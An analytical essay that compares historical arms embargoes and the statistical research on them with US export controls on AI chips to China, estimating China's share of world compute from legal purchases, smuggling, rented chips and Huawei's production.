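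The embargo ended in stages. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1021* (1995), passed the day after the parties agreed on peace terms at Dayton, Ohio, set a timetable that would begin once the Secretary-General reported that they had formally signed. The full embargo would stay in place for the first 90 days. For the next 90, countries could sell light weapons, but heavy weapons and their ammunition, mines, military aircraft and helicopters would remain banned until an arms-control agreement between the parties took effect. The remaining restrictions would end after 180 days and a further report from the Secretary-General, unless the Council decided otherwise.

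Lifting the embargo in this order makes sense if the aim was to avoid an arms race. If the Council had allowed every kind of arms trade on the first day, each side would have had a reason to buy tanks before the other did. A government that lifted a chip cut-off would face a similar problem, since the companies with the most cash could immediately place the largest orders. But this order also made the Bosnian government wait longest for the weapons it lacked most.

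### Spain, Palestine and South Asia

The arms embargo on Spain ran into trouble because governments that signed the same agreement behaved differently. When part of the army rebelled against the Spanish Republic in July 1936, the Republic kept most of the navy and air force, the main industrial areas and nearly all of the country's gold. The rebels under General Franco had the best troops, but these were stuck in Morocco until German and Italian aircraft helped fly them to Spain. Twenty-seven European countries agreed from August not to supply arms to either side. Britain largely kept to the agreement, and France did so on and off. The United States, which was not a party, barred arms sales to both sides in January 1937.

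Germany and Italy also signed, but kept sending Franco aircraft, tanks and men, mostly on credit. The Soviet Union broke the agreement too, arming the Republic from October 1936. But it wanted payment, for which the Republic sent some 500 tonnes of gold to Moscow, and Italian submarines attacked its ships on the way to Spain. The Republic's great advantage at the start had been money, and the agreement removed most of the sellers it could have bought from. Historians disagree about how much of Franco's victory this explains, since the Republic was also badly divided, but it is much clearer that the agreement did not preserve the balance of July 1936.

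The outcome of the Palestine war of 1948 depended on which side could find another arms supplier. The United States had stopped arms shipments to the region in December 1947, and on 29 May 1948, two weeks after the armies of the neighbouring Arab states entered Palestine, the Security Council called on all governments to stop supplying both Israel and the Arab states. The Arab armies began with more artillery, armoured vehicles and aircraft, but the best equipped of them relied on Britain and ran short of ammunition and spare parts because Britain obeyed the embargo.

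Israel had little heavy equipment but had already found a seller in Czechoslovakia, which needed dollars and had the Soviet Union's approval. The Czechs supplied rifles, machine guns, ammunition and fighter aircraft. Israeli agents also smuggled surplus equipment out of the United States and western Europe. Within a few months Israel had better supplied forces and more soldiers in the field. Unlike the embargo in Bosnia, which protected the side with the larger stock of weapons, the embargo in Palestine hurt that side, because its weapons needed British ammunition and Israel could bring in its purchases by sea and air.

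During the war between India and Pakistan in September 1965, the United States suspended military supplies to both. Pakistan had received most of its modern weapons from the Americans since 1954, including its best tanks and jet fighters. India bought mainly from Britain, France and the Soviet Union and made some weapons itself. An equal suspension therefore hurt Pakistan far more. The fighting stopped about two weeks later, so the embargo had more effect after the war, when Pakistan needed spare parts for its American equipment. The Soviet Union continued to supply India. Pakistan turned to China and France for new tanks and aircraft, and in 1967 the United States began to sell spare parts again, case by case.

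American weapons had given Pakistan, a smaller country, some of the best equipment in the region. They had also made it so dependent on the United States that a single decision in Washington could do it great harm.

### What decided whether the leader stayed ahead

These four wars suggest what to look for, but they are too few to show how often an equal embargo protects the stronger side. Statistical studies of many embargoes are better suited to that.

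Under an embargo, a side's advantage depends on both the weapons it starts with and the supplies it needs to keep using them. The Bosnian Serbs and the Arab states both began with more heavy weapons than their opponents, but only the Serbs kept their lead for long. A neighboring patron kept sending them fuel and parts, while the Arab states' patron complied with the embargo. A large stock can lose much of its value within months if the embargo cuts off those supplies.

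How the weaker side fared under an embargo depended on its access to sellers. Israel and Croatia had coasts and willing suppliers, and they caught up. The Bosnian government had money and several willing suppliers, but its only practical supply route ran through Croatia, which limited what got through and charged a toll. The Spanish Republic had money and a coast, but lost most of its sellers.

An embargo can also protect a military lead long enough for the stronger side to turn it into lasting gains. The Serbs used their advantage in tanks to take control of about 70% of Bosnia while their opponents could hardly respond. The military balance later improved for the government, but that did not by itself return any land. The Dayton agreement still left the Serbs with 49% of the country, though they were 31% of the population before the war. Whether the embargo "preserved" their advantage therefore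 depends on whether one measures weapons or territory.

Finally, a small supply of weapons helped more when the buyer already had plenty of what it needed to use them. Rifles helped an army with spare volunteers much more than they would have helped the Serbs, who were short of men.

### Ammunition runs out, chips keep working

An embargo can wear down even a side with a very large stock of ammunition if nobody resupplies it, because every shot depletes the stock. According to the United Nations, Serb forces fired about 1,000 shells a day into Sarajevo, Bosnia's capital, during long stretches of the war. At that rate, one siege uses up about 365,000 shells a year.

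A stock of chips has no such limit on its total output, because using all of its computing capacity today does not reduce what is available tomorrow. Developers lose chips to failures only slowly and at roughly the same rate as their rivals, and they do not attack each other's data centres. If the cut-off is complete, a lead in chips should therefore last much longer than a lead in ammunition. It resembles a lead in tanks, except that chips need fewer people to operate them and run on electricity, which chip controls do not restrict.

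Chips lose their relative value faster than weapons do when new ones keep appearing. Yugoslav tanks designed in the 1950s still decided battles in Bosnia in the 1990s. At the recent pace of improvement, a buyer with about 91,000 new AI chips could match the peak speed of a million five-year-old ones. So unequal compliance with a chip cut-off is more dangerous for the largest holders than unequal compliance with an arms embargo was in most wars. If one country with advanced factories kept developing and selling chips while the rest of the world obeyed the cut-off, its customers could overtake much larger holders, even with fewer chips, within a few years.

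A seller outside the embargo is harder to find for chips than for rifles. Czechoslovakia was one of many countries able to make a good machine gun in 1948, and by 1994 light weapons were plentiful on the world market. Advanced AI chips all depend on a handful of memory and packaging firms, so a cut-off that covered those firms would leave buyers with very few other suppliers. Smugglers could still move finished chips between owners, but they could not add to the world's supply.

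The difference between light and heavy weapons also has a rough counterpart in AI chips. A smuggled rifle is immediately useful to one soldier, and a few smuggled chips are immediately useful to a small laboratory that wants to run or adapt an existing model. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of linked chips, a large power supply and engineers who can keep the system running. Small-scale smuggling would therefore help small developers defend a niche sooner than it would help them challenge the leaders. The comparison is limited because rifles cannot be combined into a tank, but a patient buyer can combine many small purchases of the same chip into a cluster large enough for serious training, if it can also get the fast connections between them.

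An AI developer that gets all its chips from Nvidia depends on one supplier for repairs and replacements, as Pakistan depended on the United States. Google designs most of its own chips, so its position is closer to India's.

Developers without chips of their own look more like the Bosnian government, and the cloud companies they rent from look more like Croatia. A cloud company can charge more when supply is short and keep the best equipment for itself. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies compete in a market and are not at war. A cloud company loses income when it turns away a paying customer, and SpaceX was willing to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own.

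How leaders use their advantage while it lasts may matter as much as the chips. The Serbs used theirs to take territory. A developer can use a lead in compute to train better models, win customers and sign long contracts, and it would keep many of those gains after a cut-off ended. A lead in models is easier to lose than land, since a rival can catch up through better algorithms or by building on an openly released model. Customers are probably harder to win back, especially if they have spent two or three years building products around the leader's models.

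## Statistical studies of arms embargoes

Famous embargoes may not be typical, so studies that compare many embargoes are useful. Such studies can measure how many weapons arrive, how many people die, whether the target does what the United Nations demands, or how weapons are divided between the two sides. Only the last of these bears directly on concentration, and the main statistical studies don't measure it.

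### Embargoes on one side and on every side

Tierney (2005) argued in *Irrelevant Or Malevolent?* that UN arms embargoes in civil wars have mostly been useless or harmful. Outside powers rarely enforced the embargoes, which rewarded suppliers who were willing to break the rules. Tierney wanted the UN to reform partial embargoes, which cover selected groups, and to make less use of impartial ones, which cover every side, because enforcing an impartial embargo can change the course of a war in unpredictable and immoral ways.

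The two kinds need separate treatment. Suppose, for example, that a government has 100 tanks, the rebels have 10, and each side would buy 20 more if it could.

| Embargo | Government tanks | Rebel tanks | Government lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 | 4 to 1 |
| On both sides | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| On the rebels only | 120 | 10 | 12 to 1 |
| On the government only | 100 | 30 | 3.3 to 1 |

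Only an embargo on both sides of a conflict resembles a uniform chip control. An average over all arms embargoes would combine it with embargoes that have quite different effects, including one type that reduces the stronger side's lead.

The broadest set of cases comes from *United Nations Arms Embargoes* (Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, 2007), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Uppsala University. It examined the 27 mandatory embargoes that the UN imposed between 1990 and 2006. Sixteen were meant to help settle an armed conflict. Seven of these covered only particular groups or regions, and nine covered whole countries. One of the nine, imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, restricted only one side of that war. The other eight covered all sides, at least on paper.

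An embargo's wording doesn't always settle whom it covers, and its coverage can change. When the UN banned arms sales to Sierra Leone after a coup in 1997, British officials thought the ban covered everyone. The elected president, then in exile, argued that it did not apply to his government, and a senior UN lawyer said it did not apply to the West African peacekeepers. The UN embargoed all of Rwanda in 1994, then let the government buy weapons again in 1995 while keeping the embargo on the forces fighting it. A study that counts Rwanda as a single case would combine two different policies.

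### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Oxfam's *UN Arms Embargoes* cites a count of 57 major armed conflicts between 1990 and 2001, of which only eight came under a UN embargo. The Security Council tends to act when a war is already severe or one-sided, which can make an embargo look more or less effective than it is.

If the UN embargoes both sides in the war in the table, but the rebels smuggle in five tanks, the government's lead falls from 10 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1. The embargo still hurts the rebels, because with open trade the lead would have fallen to 4 to 1. Someone who compared only the ratios before and after the embargo would wrongly conclude that it helped them.

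Comparing different wars can mislead in the other direction, by overstating the embargo's effect. Suppose that in a second war, where the UN imposed no embargo, one side has twice as many tanks as the other. The lead in the embargoed war is more than three times as large, but most of that difference existed before the embargo, which made the lead only about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been.

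Measures of violence have a similar problem. If the Security Council imposes an embargo in the worst month of a war, the next month will probably be calmer anyway, and comparing the two months will make the embargo look effective.

Data on imposed embargoes also leave out threats that succeeded. Fruchart and colleagues count two cases in which a target improved its behaviour after a public threat and the UN imposed no embargo: North Korea in 1993, and Eritrea and Ethiopia in 2005. If the targets that give in most easily never come under embargo, imposed embargoes will look less effective than the overall policy of threatening and imposing them.

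A better comparison needs a plausible estimate of what would have happened without an embargo. To study smuggling, *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021) compares how arms imports changed in countries bordering a war with an embargo and in countries bordering a war without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any lasting difference between the two groups and any trend they share. It still assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the embargoes.

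### Whether fewer weapons arrive

Moore (2010) reports in *Arming the Embargoed* that exporting states have systematically violated nearly every international arms embargo. Oxfam says the same of all 13 embargoes that the UN imposed in the decade to 2006, and adds that courts convicted only a handful of the violators.

*Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) looked for signs of secret embargo violations in share prices. When fighting suddenly gets worse in an embargoed country, an arms maker that sells there illegally can expect more orders, while one that obeys the embargo has no reason to expect higher profits. The study examined 18 sudden changes in the fighting in eight embargoed countries. In 13 of the 18, the share prices of arms makers based in countries with high corruption and little openness about arms sales moved as expected if the companies were selling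 illegally. The movements implied illegal profits of about $1 million to $3 million a year per company.

An embargo can work fairly well even if suppliers break it many times. If it stops 90 of 100 shipments, suppliers have broken it ten times, but the buyer gets only a tenth of its order. So Erickson (2013), in *Stopping the legal flow of weapons*, studied how far exporters comply as well as how often they cheat. Bove and Böhmelt report that she found exporters often comply even when nobody threatens to punish them. They also cite a study of German arms exports that found no such restraint during the Cold War.

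One study covers major weapons, such as aircraft, armoured vehicles and ships, in 164 countries from 1960 to 2018. It includes compulsory embargoes by the UN and the European Union. An embargo reduced direct deliveries to the country at war, but its neighbours' arms imports rose by about 70% compared with those of countries next to wars without an embargo.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The study uses the logarithm of each year's imports, after adding 1 so that years with no imports can be included. On this scale, going from no imports to a typical year's imports is an increase of about 17 points, while the estimated effect is 0.55. If 3% of the observations made that jump and nothing else changed, the estimate would still be about 0.55.

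The study also has no direct evidence that the extra weapons crossed the border. Neighbours might have been arming themselves in case the war spread, or exporters might have been looking for customers to replace the one they had lost. But the increase appeared only where the neighbour and the embargoed country were not hostile, which is what one would expect if the neighbour was passing weapons on, as Croatia did for the Bosnian government.

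This kind of leak exists because an arms embargo leaves neighboring countries free to buy. An export-only control on chips would also leave many buyers unrestricted, and some of them might resell chips abroad, whereas a uniform worldwide control would leave no unrestricted buyer to pass chips on.

How much gets through an embargo also depends on the weapon. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2002) point out in *Sanctions Sans Commitment* that small arms may be the hardest to stop, because so many suppliers sell them and smugglers can evade even serious border controls. The Bosnian government found it much easier to get rifles than tanks.

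Fruchart and colleagues also tested whether buyers stock up before an embargo. They found 21 cases in which the Security Council or one of its permanent members publicly threatened an embargo. Deliveries of major weapons rose significantly in only two of these cases, before the embargoes on Eritrea and Ethiopia and before the embargo on Sudan. In both, the buyers had signed the contracts before the threat.

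This is only weak evidence against buying ahead. The UN carried out 16 of the threats within a year, half of them within 22 days, which is too little time to order and receive a fighter aircraft. Buyers can get rifles and ammunition faster, but there is very little public data on them.

### Violence and the target's behaviour

Arms embargoes seem to make civil wars less deadly once in force. Hultman and Peksen (2017), in *Successful or Counterproductive Coercion?*, combined data on sanctions with data on battle deaths in all of Africa's internal armed conflicts from 1989 to 2005. Fighting was less deadly under arms embargoes, but deadlier when outsiders only threatened an embargo or when they threatened or imposed economic sanctions.

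Battle deaths can fall because both sides run short of ammunition and stop fighting, or because only the weaker side runs short and gives up ground without much resistance. The stronger side wins only in the second case, so a fall in deaths isn't enough to tell which side gained.

Counts of battle deaths also leave out attacks on civilians. Jadoon and Early (2024) argue in *Embargoes, weapons, and violence* that a government weakened by an embargo may rely more on repression. They expect this effect to be smaller when the government can still buy weapons from suppliers that ignore the embargo.

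Fruchart and colleagues assessed each embargo once a year to judge whether targets changed their behaviour. In wars, they looked at whether the parties carried out peace agreements and how much fighting continued. Behaviour improved in 25.2% of 127 yearly observations. It is hard to say whether that is a good result, because they did not make the same assessments for similar wars without an embargo. Peksen (2022), in *International Sanctions against Violent Actors*, gives a similar success rate, about 30%, for sanctions in general.

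Border control seemed to matter more than UN monitoring. Excluding embargoes aimed at terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, there were 100 yearly observations. Behaviour improved in 20 of the 55 (36%) where embargoed groups had little unauthorised access to neighbouring countries, and in 9 of the other 45 (20%). It improved in 32% of observations with strong UN monitoring and 26% of those without it.

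The study acknowledges that some of the apparent benefit of border control may reflect reverse causation. A group that has already made peace has less need to smuggle weapons, so its borders will look well controlled. Similarly, behaviour improved in 47% of the observations where peacekeepers were present, but the UN may send them mainly to places where the fighting is already easing.

A sudden change of leader coincided with better behaviour in 7 of 12 cases, including Angola, where the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi died in 2002. The UN lifted its embargo on his movement later that year, but the timing alone does not show that the embargo ended the war.

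### The balance between the sides

Measuring how embargoes affect the balance requires counts of each side's weapons at several points during a war, both in wars with an embargo and in comparable wars without one. Few such counts exist for many rebel forces. Fruchart and colleagues could not find reliable public data even on deliveries of small arms, which probably made up most of the illegal trade. Their case studies show several ways an embargo can hurt one side more than the other.

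Embargo targets with weapons in storage or factories of their own had less need to import. When the UN embargoed Serbia and Montenegro in 1998, the two republics could meet their own needs and still supply weapons to other embargoed buyers. This supports the idea that an equal embargo is easier on whoever already has the most weapons or capacity to make them.

An embargo's effect also depends on whether its target can pay for smuggled weapons. In West Africa and the African Great Lakes region, embargoed groups often paid with the right to extract diamonds, timber or other resources, so only groups with something to sell, such as those that controlled a mine, could keep buying. After the UN also banned diamond imports from Angola's rebels, their revenue and ability to fight fell significantly.

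An arms embargo on all sides of a war can also hurt the government. In Liberia in 2003, the embargo was beginning to leave President Charles Taylor's forces short of supplies, while foreign supporters kept sending the rebels weapons at decisive moments. That August, Nigerian peacekeepers seized a shipment reportedly meant for Taylor's troops, and he left office the same month. Both sides generally had little ammunition in reserve, so whichever had the better supply route quickly gained an advantage.

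Both the larger studies and the histories of individual wars find that embargoes reduce deliveries without stopping them, and that neighbouring countries strongly influence who still gets weapons. The larger studies cannot test whether an equal embargo usually preserves a large initial lead. Even with perfect data on both sides' weapons, the UN's record from 1990 to 2006 offers only about eight suitable cases. If the stronger side had kept its lead in six of them, that would be weak evidence, since a coin tossed eight times lands heads at least six times about one time in seven.

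## What the controls on China did to its share of compute

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, while American companies have kept buying as many as they could get. Unlike with the arms embargoes, there are estimates of how much compute each side had and how much it added. These estimates make it possible to test the part of the model that describes how quickly a stock of chips shrinks as a share of total compute when its owner can't buy freely and everyone else can.

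### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an investigation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates what Chinese customers bought legally under each version of the rules. It relies mostly on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Rule in force | Main Nvidia chips sold to China | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on AI chips (2020 to October 2022) | A100 | 197,800 | 62,400 |
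| First rule (October 2022 to October 2023) | A800 and H800 | 237,500 | 154,600 |
| Second rule (October 2023 to April 2025) | H20 | 1,495,400 | 223,700 |

The first rule restricted chips by their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links, left the arithmetic speed roughly unchanged, and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. Chinese customers then bought about two and a half times as much compute in one year as they had in the previous two, although this comparison depends on the A100 figure, which is the least certain in the table.

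In October 2023 BIS closed this route with much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference, so the table's figure of 223,700 H100-equivalents understates how useful these chips are for serving users.

Neither rule pushed China's legal purchases below their earlier level. Chinese customers bought the H20s over at most 16 months, or at least 168,000 H100-equivalents a year, slightly more than under the first rule. But the rest of the world was buying far more each year, so China's share shrank while its purchases stayed roughly steady.

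In April 2025 the Commerce Department also began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In July the United States let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had to do so to get China to restart its exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

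President Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. The January 2026 rule put this into effect through case-by-case review and required exporters to certify that sales to China would leave enough supply for American customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, and that the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. A 25% tariff applied when the chips entered the United States for testing. These terms gave American buyers priority in any shortage, so Chinese buyers were still not treated equally.

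### What arrived in 2026

Very few H200s reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing kept them out. In January, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent got approval to buy a total of more than 400,000. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

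The first significant deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, or 5% of the January total between them. Tom's Hardware reports in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase separately, and that regulators directed companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong. But Hong Kong's 47 data centres have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts, too little to power 500,000 H200s, which need about 625.

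In November Nvidia stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would pay for 60,000 chips at $40,000 each, the approximate price of Nvidia's much faster B300. The older chips are probably cheaper, so Nvidia probably sold more than that. Some may not have reached the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong.

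In 2026 the country's own import policy held back those 600,000 chips, which represent more compute than the roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents China bought legally from Nvidia and AMD between 2020 and 2025. Any estimate of the strength of American controls based on China's falling share of compute has to account for that policy.

### How fast the older chips lost weight

By October 2023 Chinese customers had legally bought about 217,500 H100-equivalents. We can estimate what share of the world's compute that was by working backwards from Epoch AI's figures. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, an increase of 13.3 million. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which implies that 5.3 million were added in 2024 and that the stock was about 1.3 million at the end of 2023.

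On these figures, the same Chinese chips made up about 16% of the world's compute at the end of 2023, 3.3% a year later and 1.1% at the end of 2025, assuming they all still worked. The 2023 share is rough because it depends on subtracting one large estimate from another, and it could be anywhere from 10% to 25%. Even if it was only 10%, the share fell by almost 90% in two years.

Chinese companies owned more than 1% of AI compute at the end of 2025 because they kept acquiring chips. About four fifths of their compute arrived after October 2023, so their earlier purchases did little to protect their share. Most of the newer compute came from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

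The same arithmetic gives a rough forecast for 2026. If the world again adds 2.5 times as much compute as it did the year before, it will end the year with about 53 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies started the year with about 1.16 million. With no new chips, their share would fall from 5.8% to 2.2%. With the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce, their share would be 3.8%. It would have been about 5% if Beijing had also admitted the 600,000 H200s. American and Chinese policy together therefore left Chinese companies with a falling share, when the H200s might have kept it almost steady.

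Without the controls, China would probably have had much more compute. RTTNews notes that China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and a fifth of that is 4.6 million, five times Huawei's expected output. Chinese demand might not have kept pace with American demand, so 4.6 million is a rough indication of scale rather than a forecast.

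### One million H100-equivalents or nearly three million

Published estimates of China's share of the world's compute differ almost threefold. Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which it described as about an eighth of the world total, though dividing the figures gives 14%. The two estimates are compatible because ChinaTalk counts several sources of compute that Epoch AI leaves out.

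| Source of compute | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100-equivalents) | Counted in Epoch AI's 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | Yes |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 200,000 | No |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | No |
| Total | 2,840,000 | |

The first two rows add up to 1.16 million, or 5.8% of 20 million, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. Everything except the rented chips adds up to 1.81 million, or about 9%. That is near the 10% Epoch AI derived from customs records, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same chips.

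The 5% figure is the best guide to what Chinese companies could keep openly if trade stopped, while the 14% figure is closer to what their developers could use in practice at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as all of mainland China held. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions a similar estimate.

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for its total. The second part of its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates the compute that Chinese models need for training and for serving their users, and it arrives at the same 2.8 million. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the second estimate depends on how much of their fleet Chinese companies use. The calculation first gives a minimum of 558,000 and then assumes that companies use only 20% of their whole fleet at any time. If they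 use 40%, the total drops to 1.4 million.

### Compute through the back door and the front door

Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure for smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using the median would raise China's total to a little over 3 million. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would provide more compute than all the chips China bought legally or got from Huawei.

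Smuggling grew about as fast as the legal market. Epoch AI's median estimates are that 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, or between 3% and 4% of the compute the world added each year. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

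Two alleged operations account for nearly nine tenths of the compute in the public smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected, most of which had not yet been proved in court. Reporters also found dozens of small sellers. Large operations are easier to detect, so their true share of smuggled compute may be lower.

Smuggled chips are also worse value than legal ones. Epoch AI notes that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys half to two thirds as many. Nvidia also does not service them, which matters more for a large training cluster, where many chips have to keep working together, than for a few servers running a finished model.

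Renting has provided even more compute, and it was generally legal until the November 2026 rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that Tencent made in December 2025 with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, these chips equal about 37,500 H100s, nearly a quarter of the compute that all Chinese customers bought in the year when Nvidia sold them the A800 and H800. In Southeast Asia, Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

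Nobody has a good count of the chips China rents. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and the upper is all the compute left for commercial rent after subtracting what the American frontier laboratories use. She thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure.

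Chinese developers appear able to use this compute for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that such training is practical because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection is not very convincing, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and a developer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a progress report. Rented chips are often newer than anything Chinese companies can buy, so a count of chips may understate their value for training.

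A Chinese company that rents B200s in Malaysia can lose access to them if the US government changes its rules, whereas one that bought H800s in 2023 would still have them.

### Huawei runs into a memory limit

Huawei has become the largest source of new AI compute in China, but it makes far less than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, while most of Nvidia's new chips are several times faster than an H100. Huawei's output in H100-equivalents is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's.

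The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but even that may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* cites a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder puts Huawei's capacity at roughly 750,000 chips this year. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

High-bandwidth memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. Chinese companies anticipated the American controls on this memory and bought more than ten million stacks before the controls took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Huawei also got processor parts from TSMC through shell companies. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate of more than two million of these parts. Much of China's "domestic" compute in 2025 therefore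 came from Huawei chips made with stockpiled foreign components.

Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026, about two years after the rule that prompted it. A stock of components shrinks with use, unlike a stock of finished chips, so Huawei could keep increasing its output for a while after the rule only by using up the memory it had stored.

The expected output for 2026 shows how much depends on that stock.

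| Huawei chips expected in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from the stockpile or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The 910C is faster than the 950 chips, so about two fifths of the compute in this table depends on foreign memory. Huawei's main substitute is the slower memory in the 950PR. It suits the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's request, but is poorly suited to the second, when the model generates its answer.

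Memory makers in China are expanding fast, but from a very low level. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. If Huawei also used ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would rise to 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's slow chips would also be a growing part of the problem by then, because Chinese factories can't get the most advanced equipment for making processors.

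### Does shutting out Nvidia build up Huawei?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, long argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. Companies that can't buy Nvidia chips buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money for research. The buyers' engineers also find faults in Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Huawei can fix them. After some years, Chinese companies might have no reason to go back to Nvidia, and Huawei could begin to sell abroad.

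Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 90% before the controls to 50% by May 2025, and Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, later put it at zero. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as the controls tightened. It is unclear how much of that acceleration the controls caused, because demand for AI chips was growing rapidly everywhere in the same years and the Chinese government had been investing heavily in chips since well before 2022.

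McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes the opposite side in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. The production estimates support his claim about Huawei for this decade. Huawei has enough customers, and if it sells every chip it can make, an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's compute and takes little business from Huawei, at least until memory is plentiful. The hope of winning back the Chinese market by selling better chips also weakened in 2026, when Washington licensed those sales but Beijing blocked most of them.

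The argument for a rival industry looks stronger over a longer period. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but nearly as much compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025, produced in one year by a company that American chip controls could no longer restrict. The controls would still be working in 2030 if judged by China's relative position, but they would be less reassuring to anyone worried about whether China can reach a fixed level of capability.

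The limits on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while the limits on memory and factory equipment stop it from serving them all. A government could restrict memory and equipment without restricting finished chips, so evidence that the whole package held Huawei back doesn't show that the limits on finished chips did.

### The same stock if nobody could buy

When BIS restricted rentals to Chinese companies in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that this might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said total revenue would not change because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, every chip the rule denies to a Chinese tenant goes to another customer, so China's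 share falls both because it gets less compute and because its rivals get more.

A worldwide cut-off would have left Chinese companies with a larger share of the world's compute than the selective controls did, but with fewer chips. If all sales of AI chips, to Americans as well as Chinese, had stopped at the end of 2023, the Chinese companies' 217,500 H100-equivalents would have remained about 16% of the world total, by the rough estimate above. That is about three times the share they actually owned two years later. Yet they would have had less than a fifth of the compute they owned by then.

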